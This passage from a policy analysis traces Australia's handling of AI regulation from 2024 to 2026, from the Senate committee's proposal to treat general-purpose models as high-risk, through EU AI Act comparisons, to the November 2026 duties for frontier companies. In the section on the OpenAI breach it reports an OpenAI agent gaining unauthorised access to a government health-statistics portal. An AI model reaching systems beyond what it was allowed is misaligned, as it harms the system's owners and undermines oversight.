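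The submission also contains a good argument for regulating developers. The commission said that people should be accountable for risks they can effectively manage, and that users have little control over a model's quality, which depends on its developer. This is close to the majority's best reason for Recommendation 3. It suggests that laws aimed only at users would miss risks that developers are better able to manage, though it does not require an AI Act or a high-risk label.

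The commission returned to the subject in August 2025, in an interim report from its inquiry into data and digital technology. It recommended that the government pause the mandatory guardrails until it had finished reviewing existing laws for gaps. The commission estimated that AI would probably add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade. Like the industry forecasts, that is an estimate of AI's benefits, not of the guardrails' cost. The commission argued for a pause because it thought existing law could handle most of the risks, and the government later took the same approach.

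The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) made a related argument for setting objectives sector by sector before imposing guardrails. The centre belongs to an American think tank that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft help fund, though the think tank says it has complete editorial independence.

### A separate tier for general-purpose models

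The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models without calling the models high-risk. It keeps that label mainly for systems with particular uses, such as deciding whether a person is creditworthy, and regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter. If a bank builds an LLM into its credit-scoring software, the software is high-risk. The LLM's developer has the duties in the separate chapter whatever the bank does.

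Those duties increase with the model's power. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities warrant it.

| Developer's model | Duties under the EU AI Act | Duties under the guardrails and Recommendation 3 |
|---|---|---|
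| Open-source, no systemic risk | Have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data | All the guardrails that apply to developers |
| Other model, no systemic risk | The same, plus technical documentation and information for businesses that build on the model | All the guardrails that apply to developers |
| Model with systemic risk | Documentation, information and copyright duties, plus adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity | All the guardrails that apply to developers; for potentially dangerous state-of-the-art models, disclosure of the training run |

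A tiered law resolves the objection to imposing the same duties on every model, and much of the objection about small developers. It also avoids the awkwardness of putting a model on a list of uses. Under such a law, a business that uses an LLM for something harmless does not become the deployer of a high-risk system just because the model is general-purpose.

Industry bodies still disliked the threshold. The Australian Information Industry Association said that it confuses computing power with risk and might soon be obsolete. This objection has some merit, since developers keep learning to get more capability from the same amount of computing. In its statement on the European rules, BSA called a quantitative test "arbitrary" for deciding both which models are general-purpose and when a developer's duties apply. It also complained that a shifting threshold would make it hard for smaller companies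 to plan. It is difficult to satisfy both organisations, because a fixed number goes out of date and a number that regulators keep revising is harder to plan around. The European Commission's power to designate models by capability partly solves this problem but makes the rules somewhat less predictable.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding information, evaluating models, restricting their sale, and fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By late 2026, large developers selling in Europe already had to do much of what the Australian guardrails would have required. That weakens the argument that similar duties would be a heavy new cost for them.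 It also weakens the Productivity Commission's objection to special local rules, provided Australia copied the European ones.

Recommendation 3 was closer to Canada's bill, which lapsed in January 2025, than to the European Union's rules. The committee had cited consistency with other jurisdictions, including the European Union, as a reason for wanting an AI Act. But its summary of the European law, taken from a Universities Australia submission, described only banned, high-risk and largely unregulated applications, and left out the separate chapter on general-purpose models.

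## How the government handled the proposal, 2024 to 2026

The Senate committee was asking the government to finish work it had begun. In January 2024, after a public consultation, the government concluded that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI. It proposed the mandatory guardrails that September to fill the gap, but abandoned them in December 2025. Eleven months later, it announced compulsory rules for the companies that build the most advanced models.

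### A new minister and a safety institute

The government went into the May 2025 election without introducing a bill for the guardrails. Labor won, and Tim Ayres became minister for industry and science, replacing Ed Husic, who had released the proposals paper. In August the Productivity Commission advised a pause on the guardrails.

The new ministers began by promising an institute rather than a law. In November 2025, Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, said in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that the body would evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. Ayres told reporters that Australia had committed itself to such an institute in Seoul in May 2024, and that he expected it to be running early in 2026. Good Ancestors and Senator Pocock had both asked the government for something similar.

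The institute's powers were less clear. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute would ensure AI companies complied with Australian law and advise on where the law needed updating. Ensuring compliance is normally a regulator's job, and within five months the government had ruled out that role for the institute.

### The National AI Plan

On 2 December 2025 the government published its National AI Plan, which dropped the guardrails. Much of the plan was about attracting investment in data centres, supporting local AI companies and helping small businesses adopt the technology. The government would rely on existing laws and the new institute for safety. It would monitor AI and "respond to challenges as they arise", according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*.

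This was close to the Productivity Commission's advice. It reversed the industry department's position from 15 months earlier, when the department argued for acting on general-purpose models before their harms became foreseeable.

Some early commentators assumed the institute would be stronger than it turned out to be. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), quoted in Canberra Daily, said it would play an important role in holding technology companies accountable for their products and making sure they obeyed Australian law. A Professor Davis said it was difficult to rely on existing laws because people cannot complain about a decision if they do not know an algorithm made it. Algorithms help to set prices and decide who gets a loan, but the people affected may not know that a company collected their data, let alone used it to refuse them a service. The Senate committee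 had made much the same argument for a new AI Act.

### The answer to Recommendation 3

The government tabled its formal response to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the final report. It grouped the recommendations by theme, placing Recommendation 3 under AI safety and regulation with Recommendations 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 12 of the final report, three from the committee's interim report and two of Pocock's. The government gave no separate verdict on any of these twelve. By contrast, it explicitly said in the same document that it had accepted two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts.

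In effect, the government turned down the proposal, at least for the time being. It made established laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and declined to write the AI Act that the committee had requested in Recommendation 1. Without the Act, there would be no list of high-risk uses to which general-purpose models could be added. The government therefore never had to say whether it considered such models high-risk, and its response does not use the term.

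The response describes AI as a whole as a "general-purpose technology", comparable to electricity and the internet. It also does not treat general-purpose models as a category that might need its own rules. Electricity is an odd precedent for relying on laws about how a technology is used, since governments also regulate those who generate and supply electricity.

The government amended the criminal code in August 2024 to cover sexually explicit deepfakes, promised to restrict "nudify" apps, reviewed the rules for AI in medical devices and began updating privacy law. The Department of Home Affairs was coordinating a group of agencies on AI and synthetic biology, a field in which misuse could be catastrophic. But most of these measures dealt with one harmful use or one sector, and none required the developer of an LLM to test it before release. The closest to such a requirement was a promised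 "digital duty of care", which would make technology companies responsible for preventing a range of online harms but was not yet law in April 2026.

This is hard to reconcile with the government's January 2024 finding that existing rules had gaps. The government did not argue that it had since closed those gaps or that it had been wrong about them. It said that Australia had "strong protections in place to address many risks", and in the same passage that a comprehensive regulatory approach was essential and that regulation had to keep pace with the technology. Both statements could be true, but the second supports new rules as much as existing ones.

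The institute was meant to help existing rules keep up with AI. It would receive $29.8 million over four years and then $7.9 million a year to test frontier models, share its findings with ministers and regulators, and work with similar bodies abroad. The response says that the institute "will not be a regulator", and mentions no power to make a company hand over a model or fix a fault found in testing. Developers would have had the least choice about those two things under a law with compulsory testing and conformity assessment.

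At about the same time, the government was relying on agreements with individual companies. In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, Ayres and Charlton announced a memorandum of understanding in which the American developer Anthropic agreed to align any future Australian operations with the expectations for data centres that the government had published on 23 March. Within four months, the government had decided to turn those expectations into law.

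### Mandatory standards, at first for data centres

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the change at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. In his *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), the government promised a set of Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory", with legislation to reach Parliament early in 2027. This was a change of direction, as Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported, but the government had not yet returned to the guardrails.

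Most of the obligations Albanese described were for large data centres, which would have to underwrite new power supplies, pay their full share of grid connection costs, put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and use little water. The other main subject was copyright. Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, including over the price, and called anything less "theft", the word the Senate committee had used. His speech included no requirement to test models for dangerous abilities.

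Albanese's reasons would nonetheless have supported such a duty. His main argument was that governments would have done much better to set limits on social media a decade earlier, when they first understood the platforms' reach, and that Australia could still act early on AI. He also argued that Australia had bargaining power because AI companies need land and energy, but would lose it once they had built what they wanted. Albanese conceded that the government's approach had been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector", which was close to the Senate committee's reason for rejecting Option 1 of the proposals paper.

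A government can attach conditions to a data centre that a company wants to build in Sydney, but it has much less bargaining power over a developer that trains its model in another country and sells access to Australians over the internet. This matters for Recommendation 3 because most of the models that worried the Senate committee come from abroad.

Albanese also said that the government did not aim to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out on investment altogether. Industry had made the same argument against the guardrails. The accompanying media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, mentioned verifying compliance with "safety" requirements but did not describe them, and left consumer safety for a later announcement.

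That announcement came the same month. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, listed five pieces of work: the digital duty of care, privacy reform, safety at work, consumer law, and rules for automated decisions by federal agencies. It described the duty of care as putting the onus on "AI companies" to build safety into their products, whereas the April response had referred to technology companies in general. It also reported that the institute had begun testing frontier systems. Otherwise, the list continued April's approach of fixing laws one subject at a time.

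The ADM+S Centre published an assessment that described the July standards as a good starting point but noted that nobody yet knew how well the government would implement them. It also called for much more action on misinformation, deepfakes, unsafe health apps and threats to public security.

### The OpenAI breach and the joint committee

On 20 August, both Houses set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The committee had members from both Houses, was separate from the one that had written Recommendation 3, and had until 30 November to report.

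In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for health statistics, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The breach involved no personal details. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI sent the notification to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. The government commissioned a rapid review.

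The incident suggests that the risk of a general-purpose model does not lie only in how customers use it. The model was a prototype that OpenAI was still training, and no Australian business had deployed it. A list of high-risk uses would have been little help, because only OpenAI was in a position to prevent the breach or report it promptly.

The guardrails may not have helped. They centred on what a developer had to do before releasing a model, and the model in this incident had not been released. Under the department's outline, deployers would have reported incidents to developers, which would not have informed the government of an incident the developer already knew about. Officials might have learned that the model existed through the proposed duty to disclose large training runs, if that duty had covered training overseas. The incident strengthens the case for regulating developers,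 but it does not show that Recommendation 3 was the right way to do it.

The joint committee sent the prime minister its early advice on the night of 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to the committee earlier that month and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

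The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that the government had been accused of vetting the inquiry's letter and that one senator was worried about interference. The letter may therefore not have been wholly independent pressure on the government.

Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, the committee's opposition co-chair, spoke to reporters about copyright, arguing that Australian rights holders needed control over their material and payment for it. But the committee he co-chaired had now proposed putting outside experts inside AI companies. In its 2024 dissent, the Coalition had expected existing law, with amendments, to provide most of the regulation.

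### Six duties for frontier companies

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and six duties for "frontier" AI companies, to form part of the Australian Standards. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. Albanese, whose government had dropped the guardrails less than a year earlier, said that other parts of the world had shown what happens "without guardrails or standards".

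The six duties appear in So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*. Several resemble guardrails from 2024.

| Duty announced in November 2026 | Nearest guardrail from 2024 |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment | Part of data governance |
| Identify and reduce major risks from models | Risk management |
| Tell the government about incidents | None; deployers would have told developers |
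| Allow independent assessment of models | Testing and conformity assessment, though perhaps by the developer itself |
| Publish and maintain a safety and security framework | Accountability |
| Keep up with changing standards | None |

The new duties are stricter than the proposed guardrails in two ways. They require outside assessment, which the department had left open, and they involve the government when something goes wrong. But they are also much narrower. Unlike the guardrails, they would not make organisations tell people when AI was involved in a decision about them, or give them a way to challenge it. A person wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm would still have to rely on existing law.

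The government's plan does not use the "high-risk" label. Whether a company has duties would depend on how advanced its models are, not on a list of uses. The government describes frontier companies as developers of the "most technologically advanced models", according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Under this description, the rules would cover some general-purpose models but not the great majority. A university laboratory that adapts an open model would probably have no duties, nor would an accounting firm that uses a chatbot to summarise its meetings. This answers industry's strongest complaints about Recommendation 3 and the safety group's objection to a single set of duties for everyone.

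The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) noted that much would depend on where the government sets the threshold for a frontier firm. The department had asked about thresholds in 2024, but two years later the government still had not answered publicly. The announcement also referred to frontier *companies*, so it was unclear whether the duties would apply to all of a company's models or only to its most capable. If OpenAI counted as a frontier company and the duties covered all its models, a small OpenAI model could carry duties that an equally capable model from a start-up did not.

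Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026) reports that the rules would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. That is broader than the July plan for data centres and could cover developers that train their models elsewhere, if "operate" includes selling access from abroad.

The government had also not settled the penalties, promising only that they would be significant. Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI, told the news agency AAP that the digital duty of care might be a guide, a law that would fine social media companies up to $109.2 million. Shen thought a lower maximum would look too lenient, while a much higher one could discourage investment that the government was still trying to attract. The largest developers could afford even $109.2 million. Shen also pointed out that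 a company can leave a market of Australia's size more easily than a larger one.

The rapid review had also suggested using criminal law, including a possible offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct. By accepting the review, the government committed itself to less than the headlines implied. For example, the review recommended that officials *consider* a mandatory reporting scheme but created no duty itself, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) explains. The firm promise of incident reporting comes from the six duties.

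OpenAI said it would work with the government on drafting the law. Its response was milder than the industry's response to the guardrails, perhaps because the company had just had to apologise, and perhaps because the new duties resemble those large developers already have in Europe. The government had published no estimate of compliance costs. In the ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, unions praised the mandatory protections and the plan for a dedicated regulator to enforce them.

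Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted the country to attract the computing used for training and saw copyright licensing as the main barrier. A country can enforce rules on developers that train their models elsewhere, as the European Union does by controlling access to its market. A regulator has more leverage, however, over a company with expensive facilities in the country, and access to Australia's market is worth less to developers than access to the EU's.

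### The joint committee's final report

The joint committee published its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee supported an AI safety regulator, which the prime minister had already announced, and asked Parliament to create a permanent committee to monitor AI. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee also backed training frontier AI models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do it.

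Copyright drew more political attention. The committee recommended a mechanism to pay Australian creators when companies train models on their work, with penalties for companies that do not comply. The Coalition supported Labor's AI copyright change, but the music industry opposed it, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). The copyright debate stayed separate from the question of whether a model was dangerous, as it had in the Senate inquiry.

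None of this was law when the joint committee reported. The July speech had set a target of early 2027 for the Australian Standards. But when Albanese added the safety duties in November, the government gave no date for introducing the legislation and said it would consult further before releasing more details.
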